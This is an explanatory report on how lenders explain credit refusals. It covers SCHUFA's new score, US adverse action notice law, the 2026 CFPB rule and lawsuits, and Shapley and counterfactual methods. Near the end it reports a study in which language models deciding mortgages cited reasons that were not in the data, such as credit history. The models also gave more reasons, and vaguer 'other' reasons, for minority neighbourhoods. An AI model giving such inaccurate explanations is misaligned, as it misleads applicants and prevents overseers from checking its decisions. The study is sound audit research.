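SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in March 2026. It had previously calculated six scores for different industries from more than 250 criteria, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). The trade association BIIA reported that consumers received a "basic score", which differed from the figure businesses saw. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA states that consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time, and that anyone can add up the points. It attributes the change to new consumer habits since 2016 and people's wish to control their data, so the judgment may not have been the cause.

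SCHUFA's new score gives each criterion its own points and adds them up, so the list of points accounts exactly for the total. This removes one of the problems in Ana's case, where two entries lowered the score only in combination. Advice based on the list can still be wrong if one step, such as taking out a new credit card, affects several criteria.

The vzbv analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's scores had dropped during the changeover although their finances had not changed, and they received only general replies when they asked why. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but scored 695. Another could correct the age of his address only by paying for an official certificate. The advice centres selected especially striking cases, so the analysis does not show how common such problems are.

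Some of these complaints would remain even if every consumer could see every point. "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" asked one person whose score depended partly on housing history. An exact list of points would not explain why housing history counts. Górski argues that a technical explanation can formally comply with the law and still tell consumers little of use, and that lenders should also have to justify their decisions by legal and social standards.

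### Two accounts of one refusal

Suppose Ana now asks both companies. The scoring firm writes that she would have scored 580 with low card balances, and the bank writes that it requires 575. She needs both letters to work out that low balances would have been enough. She has to make that connection herself and hope that both letters refer to the same score. She could not have combined them under SCHUFA's old practice of showing consumers one figure and businesses another.

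The two letters may also omit something that matters to her next application. Suppose the bank also refuses people who changed jobs in the past six months. Ana pays off her card, reaches a score of 580 and starts the new job she has been considering. The bank turns her down again. The scoring firm did not know about the rule, and the bank had no reason to mention it in explaining the first refusal, which had nothing to do with the rule.

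One letter from the bank could set out the points, the cut-off and any other rules that apply to her. Article 18(8) comes closest to requiring such a letter, since it covers both the logic of the assessment and its effects on the decision. If the score's points are published, the bank has most of what it needs to write one. If the scoring firm keeps its formula secret, the bank can pass on only what the firm tells it.

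## What must an American lender tell someone it turns down?

An American lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. If it used a credit report, it must also name the company that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it considered. If Ana had applied to an American bank for her car loan, she could have learned about the score and the refusal from a single letter. But the letter may be very short, because the bank does not have to say how much each reason counted or what would have changed the result.

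### Why lenders have to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the act, quotes the Senate's 1976 aim that lenders should not refuse anyone for characteristics that "have nothing to do with his or her creditworthiness".

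The 1976 amendments also gave rejected applicants the right to be told why. The Senate committee behind the amendments argued that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It expected applicants to benefit too, by learning where their credit was weak and by correcting lenders' mistakes.

Having to give a reason deters discrimination best when the lender has no legitimate reason to give, but most applicants' files contain one. A loan officer who turned Ana down because she is a woman could write "late payments" on the notice. If she had in fact paid late, the officer would be lying only about how much that mattered. To expose the lie, Ana would have to know that the bank had lent to men with the same record, and the notice contains nothing about other applicants.

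### What Regulation B requires

ECOA left the details to the Federal Reserve, which issued them as Regulation B. In 2011 a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took over the job and republished the text with only technical changes in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the duty to notify applicants, and its *Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary on that section.

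Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it must answer within 30 days. An American applicant may have to ask for reasons, as a European one does, but the lender must tell her that she can. The same duty applies if Ana makes only an informal enquiry and the bank looks at her details and tells her that it would not approve a loan, because that counts as a refusal.

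A lender that had enough information to decide may not give "incomplete application" as its reason for turning someone down. If it did not have enough, it can refuse on that ground. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender can instead write to the applicant, list what is missing and set a reasonable deadline.

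The lender must give specific reasons. Section 1002.9 rules out two common explanations: that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A bank that told Ana only that she "did not meet our lending criteria" would therefore break the law.

| Rule in the commentary | What it means for Ana |
|---|---|
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored" | The bank cannot blame her income if nobody looked at it |
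| The lender may not leave out a principal reason | If her card balance was one, it must appear |
| There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help | The bank could list all four entries that lowered her score |
| The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her | "Card balances" is enough, without "too high" |
| The lender must name the real factor even if its relevance is unclear | If the age of her car counted, the notice must include it |

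The first and last rules are demanding. A lender cannot replace an odd-looking factor in its explanation with one that sounds more sensible and would be easier to defend.

The guidance on four reasons is harder to apply to a model with many inputs. Ana lost 95 points over four entries, so a list of four covers the whole loss. Suppose another model spread the same loss over 40 entries, and the four largest took off 5 points each. A notice with four accurate reasons would account for only 20 of the 95 points. The commentary also does not define how much a factor must contribute to be "principal", so the lender has some choice about how many reasons to list.

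Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. They can compare Ana's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and name the factors on which she falls furthest short. The two comparisons can produce different lists. If people who only just pass also tend to have short credit histories, a short history will look like a minor weakness in the first comparison and a serious one in the second. Both methods assume that every factor has its own points, so they are hard to apply to a model whose factors interact, as Ana's card balances and credit history do.

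If a lender decides in stages, the reasons it gives must come from the stage the applicant failed. Ana's first notice would cover only the factors in her score. If she later passed on her score but the bank rejected her under its rule about recent job changes, the second notice would have to name that rule.

### A weak notice and a specific one

Here is a notice that a bank might send Ana:

> We cannot approve your application for a car loan. The principal reasons are delinquent past or present credit obligations with others and the number of recent inquiries on your credit bureau report.

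Both reasons use the wording of a sample form in the appendix to Regulation B, and both are accurate. The notice is probably lawful, unless a court found that the two entries it omits were also principal reasons. Even if Ana understands that a "delinquent obligation" is a late payment, she cannot tell which payments the bank means. The notice also does not mention her outdated card balance.

A more specific notice might read:

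> We cannot approve your application for a car loan. The main reasons are:
>
> - two payments reported late in the past year;
> - five applications for credit in the past six months;
> - a card balance of $4,700 on a limit of $5,000, as reported in February;
> - a credit history of only 18 months.

Ana cleared her card in March, so she would spot the error as soon as she read the third line. She could also match the late payments to her hospital stay. The law does not require the bank to give her the amounts and dates, although they are already in the file used to calculate her score. It also does not require the bank to tell her that a low card balance would have got her the loan.

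A busy lender using the sample form may also tick whichever item looks closest. Under the appendix, this is not enough if the lender did not actually use that factor.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell credit reports. A lender that turns someone down even partly because of such a report must give her the bureau's name and contact details. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that she can dispute any errors in it.

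Since 2011 the lender has also had to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. Congress added this requirement in the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) revised the sample notices so that a lender can meet both statutes with one letter.

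The two lists explain different things, and the CFPB does not accept the key factors behind a score as a substitute for the reasons behind a refusal. Suppose the bank had considered Ana's income as well as her score, and refused her mainly because her income was low. "Late payments" would correctly explain her score, but it would be misleading as the reason for the refusal. An American bank must explain both the score and the refusal, but it need not disclose its cut-off, so Ana might learn that she scored 540 but not that she needed 575.

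The FCRA also requires the lender to state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in Germany. American law accepts that argument, but the lender must still explain the decision, no matter who calculated the score.

The free report would show Ana the outdated card balance even if her notice did not mention it. Once she disputed the entry, the bureau would have to investigate, normally within 30 days. Europeans can also get a copy of their data, but they have to think of asking, whereas an American lender tells applicants about the free report when it turns them down, possibly because of an error.

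What a lender must disclose under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) depends on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history. If a reporting company supplied it, the lender must name that company. If it came from another outside source, such as a landlord, the applicant has to ask in writing to learn what kind of information it was. The FCRA also covers employers and landlords who use such reports, but they don't have to give the statement of reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires of lenders. A rejected tenant may therefore learn who supplied the report but not what in it counted against her.

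### When a vendor built the model

ECOA requires the creditor to give reasons, and neither the regulation nor the commentary exempts a creditor that bought its model. A company that only licenses software to a lender has no duty to the applicant under either statute. A credit bureau that also sells scores must correct its files and disclose a score on request, but it does not have to explain a lender's refusal.

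Ana's bank would therefore have to get the true factors from the scoring firm, which itself depends on a licensed model it cannot inspect. These two statutes don't entitle the bank to that information from the model's developer. The bank has to negotiate for it in its contracts, although Colorado has passed a law on what developers must give deployers.

Regulation B contains two excuses that a lender might try if its reasons turn out to be wrong. The first covers mistakes by a third party that sends the notice on the lender's behalf. The CFPB does not hold the lender liable for these if it supplied accurate information in time and had reasonable procedures to prevent such violations. This doesn't help a bank that gave the third party false reasons. The second excuse covers inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors. It might protect a bank whose vendor sent the wrong codes one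 afternoon because of a software fault, but it would be much harder to use for a method that produced misleading reasons every day and that the bank had never tested.

### The withdrawn circulars

In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB said that a lender could not use a model that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model was no defence. In a 2023 circular on the sample forms, it added that if a model counted an applicant's profession against her, for example, the lender could not simply tick "income insufficient". The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

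The withdrawal removed an interpretation of the rules, but the rules themselves remain in force. Lenders must still describe accurately the factors they used, and under the appendix it is still not enough to tick the closest reason on the list. A bank that cannot find out why its model refused Ana still cannot write her a lawful notice. It is now harder to predict how the CFPB would treat a bank that said its model was too complex to explain.

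State attorneys general and applicants can also enforce the law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its use of AI in lending and other practices. The allegations included inaccurate adverse action notices. Applicants can sue under ECOA for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but they first have to suspect that the reasons the lender gave them are false.

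### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB changed another part of Regulation B, the part on discrimination. The regulation had applied an "effects test" since 1977, so a lender could break the law without meaning to. If a practice produced worse results for a protected group, the lender had to justify it, and even a justified practice was unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative existed. The new rule abolishes this test. Using a neutral-looking factor now counts as discrimination only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic in order to favour or disadvantage people.

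The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. It keeps the duty to give reasons but changes what an applicant can do with them. Suppose the bank truthfully told Ana that it refused her because she had not been in her job long, and suppose this factor excluded far more women than men. Under the effects test, she could have used statistics to make the bank justify the factor. On the CFPB's new reading, the refusal is lawful unless someone intended the difference.

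The National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit that works against housing discrimination, sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May. The Alliance and its fellow plaintiff Rise Economy were the first consumer groups to challenge the rule, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). Two companies that help lenders test for discrimination joined them, alleging that they have lost work because lenders now want fewer tests. The companies have an obvious financial interest, but if the allegation is true, lenders are also learning less about how their own models treat different groups.

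The main dispute is over the statute's wording. According to the complaint, the CFPB decided that the "best reading" excludes the effects test and that it therefore did not need to consider the statute's purpose. The plaintiffs reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. They argue that the Supreme Court read the same language to cover effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case, and that the 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs*. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The reference to *Griggs* is better evidence than the rejected bills, since Congress can reject a bill for many reasons.

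The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule. It allowed 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and they argue that Russell Vought had no lawful authority to run the agency as acting director. If they won only on these points, the court could strike down the rule without deciding what ECOA means.

The rule took effect on 21 July (WRE News, *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB*, 2026). The plaintiffs had not asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and both sides have agreed to ask Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in that state on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

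Judges do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. Mortgage applicants can also turn to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court in 2015 accepted claims based on discriminatory effects, but that act does not cover car loans.

### Bank supervisors and AI lending

Bank regulators could check the reasons themselves, because their examiners can look inside a bank, but their new guidance gives examiners little to enforce. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version, which covers how banks should test and monitor models, including those they buy. Examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

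The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It covers a conventional credit score but would not cover a chatbot that a bank used to assess Ana's file, although the bank would still owe her accurate reasons. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that banks must now work out many of the problems of AI themselves.

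The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. The OCC acknowledges that AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and it suggests that banks could consider explainability when they classify a system's risk. It also confirms that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, and the framework creates no new requirements.

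Senior officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about how much to worry about AI. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, believes that AI can widen access to credit and that each bank should choose when and how to innovate, according to FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI*. Governor Michael Barr has been more cautious. He gave two speeches on AI in November 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* and *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. On 18 November, PYMNTS reported that Barr had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An accurate notice would not reveal this problem, because it could list "rental history" as a reason and the applicant could not tell that it was standing in for race.

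The advocacy group Better Markets criticised the OCC framework later that month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes Evan LeFlore, a Better Markets director, who asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible. The group also says the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary supports this complaint. According to the summary, examiners should not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but a bank's board "may" set one.

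Better Markets wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision they make with AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles applicants to the main reasons for such decisions, so this proposal would add to the law only if it required more detail or better proof. The group's other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would be a larger change, because neither that act nor the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone to compare the reasons in a notice with the model that produced them.

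## How are reasons extracted from a complex model, and are they the true ones?

To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender compares the applicant with someone the model would have approved and divides the difference in predicted risk among the entries in the file. With a simple scorecard, this is subtraction. With a complex model, the lender also has to decide how to treat entries that matter only in combination. In both cases, the choice of whom to compare the applicant with can change the reasons on the notice. A language model can also write reasons, but in a 2026 test one such model cited applicants' credit history as a reason even though that history was not in the data it was given.

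### Points on a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each entry and adds them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains how modellers usually set the points. They first compare how common an entry is among borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. If 20% of defaulters had nearly used up their card limits but only 5% of the others had, the ratio is 4. Its natural logarithm, 1.39, is the entry's "weight of evidence". A regression then scales these values to allow for the other entries. A nearly full card lowers everyone's score by the same number of points, whether they have paid on time for fifteen years or missed a payment last month.

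Suppose Ana also applies to a credit union that uses such a scorecard and requires 200 points. She gets 150. To choose its reasons, the credit union can use either of the example methods in the commentary on Regulation B: comparing her with people who just passed, or with all applicants. With these invented averages, the two methods disagree:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
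|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 50 | 15 | 52 | 17 |
| Card balances | 45 | 55 | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 62 | 22 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 55 | 244 | 94 |

A two-reason notice would list late payments and recent applications under the first method, but late payments and card balances under the second. Only the second notice would lead Ana to check her card balance, which is out of date. Both notices are true. The first leaves out her balances because people who just pass this scorecard tend to have fairly high balances too, so hers do little to explain why they got loans and she didn't.

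The CFPB accepts either of these example methods, and any other that produces substantially similar results. Both examples date from 1982, according to the CFPB's archived blog post *Innovation spotlight*. In that post, the agency acknowledged that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI models.

### Dividing up a combined effect

Some newer credit models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. In such a model, the effect of a maxed-out credit card can depend on the rest of the applicant's credit file, so the card has no fixed number of points that a lender could compare.

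Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this case in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. The analyst starts with a reference applicant, a file that the model would approve, and switches its entries one at a time to the refused applicant's values. The analyst averages each entry's effect on the predicted risk over every possible order of switching, as in the table of Ana's lost points. That average is the entry's baseline Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the gains from a game among cooperating players.

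For an entry *i*, the formula is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* entries. *f*(*S*) is the model's output for a file in which the entries in *S* have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The square brackets give the effect of switching entry *i* after the entries in *S* have switched, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those entries come before *i*. The values always add up to the full difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants. The model has to score 2ⁿ files, which is 1,024 for ten entries and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty manageable.

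The researchers measure risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. In their example, which uses simulated credit card data, the lender refuses anyone with more than a 25% risk of default. One refused applicant had a risk of 85.8%. Three overlapping measures of late payment accounted for 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference from the reference applicant, and length of credit history for 26.5%. A notice listing the four largest reasons would therefore have included late payment three times in slightly different forms. To avoid this, they grouped overlapping measures and switched each group as a whole. Late payments then accounted for 75.7% of the difference and credit history for 30.2%. These add up to more than 100% because other entries counted in the applicant's favour.

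This kind of grouping does not help when two quite different entries matter only together. Shanklin and colleagues, whose example inspired Ana's figures at the bank, imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high card use. Together, these raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

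In half of all orders, card use switches after credit history and is credited with the whole 4, and in the other half it switches first and is credited with nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 2, and credit history's is the same. A notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries.

Yet correcting either entry in the omitted pair would remove the whole 4, dividing the odds of default by about 55. Correcting the late payments would divide them by about 20, and correcting the enquiries by about 12. As in Ana's case, the notice omits the two corrections that would help most on their own. For someone who plans to correct two entries, correcting the two on the notice would remove 5.5, while correcting both in the omitted pair would still remove only 4, because the second correction adds nothing. The best choice would be to correct the late payments and one entry from the pair, which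 would remove 7.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the question of which of these notices is faithful to the model has no answer until someone decides what the notices are supposed to mean. A list of reasons could mean that the refusal depended on those entries, or that those entries would have been enough to cause it.

Researchers have a test for each meaning. To test dependence, they remove the named entries and see how far the model's output falls. To test sufficiency, they keep only the named entries and see how much of the output remains. Removing an entry from a credit file means replacing it with the reference applicant's value. Applied to the same example, the tests give these results in log-odds, with higher figures better in every column:

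| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Dependence: risk removed by fixing both | Sufficiency: risk left after fixing everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and enquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and card use | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Card use and credit history | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The notice that names late payments and card use ranks first on dependence and last on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three published tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

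They think a notice's faithfulness can still be judged, because once a lender has fixed what the notice claims and which comparison it rests on, the claim is either accurate or not. The lender must justify those choices by the law and the notice's purpose. They think the rules for American notices favour a reference applicant close to the approval standard, because the notice must explain why the lender did not approve the loan. They find nothing in the rules that settles how to treat a combined effect. Dividing it avoids counting the same 4 twice, which makes sense for a lender that wants to account for the whole difference, but it is little use to an applicant looking for an error.

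The same uncertainty affects tests of commercial products. In 2023, FinRegLab, a research organisation, tested tools for writing these notices, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that it judged the reasons by different criteria. A tool could do well on those criteria and still leave out the card entry.

### Whom to compare the applicant with

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a reference applicant with the best or nearly the best values in every entry. They think more typical values, such as the median, may be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest file that the model would approve, which shows the applicant the smallest change she needs. But that file is different for every applicant, which makes the method harder to explain to many customers. The procedure works with any of these references, and their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each entry.

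That choice matters for another applicant in the illustration, who had a 29.4% risk of default, compared with 1.6% for the reference applicant. The two were 3.24 apart in log-odds, but the refused applicant was only 0.22 above the cut-off. The Shapley values therefore mostly explain why this person was not an excellent customer, when the applicant presumably wanted to know why the lender said no. They attribute 59.5% of the difference to length of credit history, which the applicant can only increase by waiting. Three recent enquiries accounted for 1.01 of the 3.24, so one fewer might have been enough for approval.

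Even when a lender compares refused applicants only with people who barely passed, the leading reason for a refusal can depend on which of those people it chooses. Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov simulated a lender that compares each refused applicant with 50 people just above the cut-off. They chose the 50 either at random or by how similarly the model's trees sorted them and the applicant. Switching methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

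In one case, an applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The randomly chosen comparison group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% of them had any late payments, so late payments became the leading reason. Everyone in the similar comparison group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card debt became the leading reason. The researchers picked this case because the shift was unusually large. They say the lender has to decide which group is appropriate because the mathematics cannot settle that choice.

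In the same case, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the file counted against the applicant in the random comparison. The simulated population was designed so that, among heavy card users, people with newer files were safer. If a notice had listed "length of credit history" as a reason, this applicant would have read it as "too short", even though the calculation was correct.

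Shapley values also come in several versions, which measure an entry's effect by replacing it with different values. The baseline version uses the reference applicant's value. Others average over values from all applicants, or only from those who resemble the applicant in other respects. Supporters often cite a proof that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the proof settles little because the versions give very different results. Some give credit to entries that the model never uses.

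*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a simple example in which the version that averages over similar applicants gave an entry the model did not use as much credit as one it did, because the two were correlated. A lender using this version could unknowingly name a factor it never scored, which the commentary on Regulation B does not allow. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed the baseline version partly to avoid this problem. That version has its own proof of uniqueness, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

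A lender may get different results when it retrains its model, even if it never changes its method. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed that starts the training. The models predicted defaults almost equally well. They then ranked the factors in each model by their Shapley values and found that the stability of a factor's rank depended on its importance. Lin and Wang ranked factors across all customers, so they did not measure how many people would receive a different notice after retraining.

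### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation does not divide anything up. If *x* is the refused applicant's file and *f* is the model, the explanation is the closest file to *x* that the model would approve:

$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\ d(x,z)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(z)=\text{approve}$$

The difficulty lies in *d*, the distance between two files. A program cannot find the smallest change until someone has decided whether $5,000 more income is a bigger change than another year in the same job. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, suggested dividing each change by a measure of how much that entry varies among applicants and adding up the results:

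$$d(x,z)=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-z_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median value. This formula favours explanations that change only a few entries, and these are easier to read.

They showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They asked what would have made the network predict an average result. The network predicted a slightly above-average result for one student, who had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. When the distance measure ignored the different scales of the two numbers, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same exam score. When it accounted for the scales, the answer was an exam score of 34 and almost the same grade average.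 For another student, the measure that ignored scale gave an impossible grade average of 8.4.

For Black students, the program also changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. It left white students' race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from this, because a counterfactual reveals only some of what a decision depends on. A counterfactual that changes race shows that race mattered, but race may still have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

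Barocas and colleagues object that the spread of values in a lender's data has little to do with how hard a change is for the applicant. Based on its own data, one lender might treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income while another treats it as equal to $10,000, so the same person could get different advice from each. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure the money, effort or time a change takes, but these differ from person to person and the lender does not know them. Someone who needs the loan now may prefer to look for a better-paid job, while someone who can wait six months may qualify simply by waiting.

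Changing one entry can also change others. The job-changer in Barocas and colleagues' example earned more but lost his length of service. An employee who instead waits for a pay rise also gains time in the job, and so may need a smaller rise than the explanation specified. In some models, a change helps only up to a point. If a model rates people with two to four years in their jobs above those with five, an applicant who follows the advice to stay longer can stay too long.

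A counterfactual explanation also depends on what counts as success. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so a counterfactual might describe how to get an expensive loan but omit the different changes needed for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

Offering several counterfactuals would let applicants choose among them, but a lender that offered enough of them would gradually reveal its model. Existing software may not offer much variety. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all current tools produce one kind of sufficient reason. For Ana's bank, low card balances would have been sufficient for approval but not necessary, since a longer credit history would also have worked.

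Each of these methods leaves decisions to the lender, which has an interest in the answer. This supports the 2022 warning by Bordt and colleagues that a company can pick a convenient explanation from several defensible ones. Without lying, a lender could calculate Ana's reasons against two reference groups and send her the list less likely to make her complain. The commentary does not require the lender to choose a method in advance, and Ana would see only the finished notice.

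### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can decide on an application and then generate an explanation in plain words, without computing Shapley values or distances. But nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what influenced the decision.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders refused in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers made a second version of each application, with the same income, debts and loan but a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The only two lines that changed in the file were the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and its relative income, which they kept within 10% of the original.

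They gave both versions to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of them adapted for finance. Each model had to approve or refuse the loan and, if it refused, choose its reasons from the nine standard codes that American mortgage lenders use. Three of the four models refused the minority version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority one. The difference in the number of reasons was significant in between 8 and 14 of the 15 combinations, depending on the model. These are some of the larger gaps:

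| Model and applications | Result | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic areas, New York | Refused | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic areas, New York | Average number of reasons | 3.47 | 2.56 |
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic areas, New York | Cited "other" | 51.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic areas, New York | Cited collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black areas, Georgia | Cited credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |

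The last row is the clearest evidence of false reasons. The application contained no information about credit history, yet the finance model cited a problem with it in almost half of its refusals even when the neighbourhood was white. The collateral figures are harder to interpret because the model may have used the neighbourhood to estimate what the property was really worth, even though the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both versions.

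Mistral refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found almost nothing wrong. But the reasons it gave were very different. None of the nine codes refers to the neighbourhood, so a model that relied on it could have indicated this only by choosing "other". An applicant who reads "other" has nothing to correct or dispute, and that reason probably isn't specific enough for Regulation B.

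The researchers also tried telling the models to be fair. When they instructed Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, the average gap in its refusals fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But the model now cited credit history significantly more often for minority versions in 10 of the 15 combinations, which it had not done before. When the researchers gave a general instruction to comply with fair lending law, the number of combinations in which the four models cited "other" significantly more often for minority versions rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

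These gaps may be larger or smaller in real lending. The public records lack credit scores and employment history, and without them a model may rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers did not use each model's own prompt format, which may have changed how the models responded to the fairness instructions. They also tested no large or proprietary models, which they think lenders are more likely to use. But a lender can run the same test on any model by submitting a file twice with one entry changed and comparing the decisions. This gives better evidence of what affected the decision than the model's own explanation.

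### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would have to be as complicated as the model. A simpler explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person affected by a decision cannot tell which ones.

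A scorecard avoids this problem. Each factor's contribution is the applicant's points minus the reference applicant's points, with no averaging over orders. SCHUFA's new score in Germany works the same way. Ana's credit union still has to choose between its two comparison groups, but anyone with the table of points and averages can repeat the calculation and see what difference the choice made.

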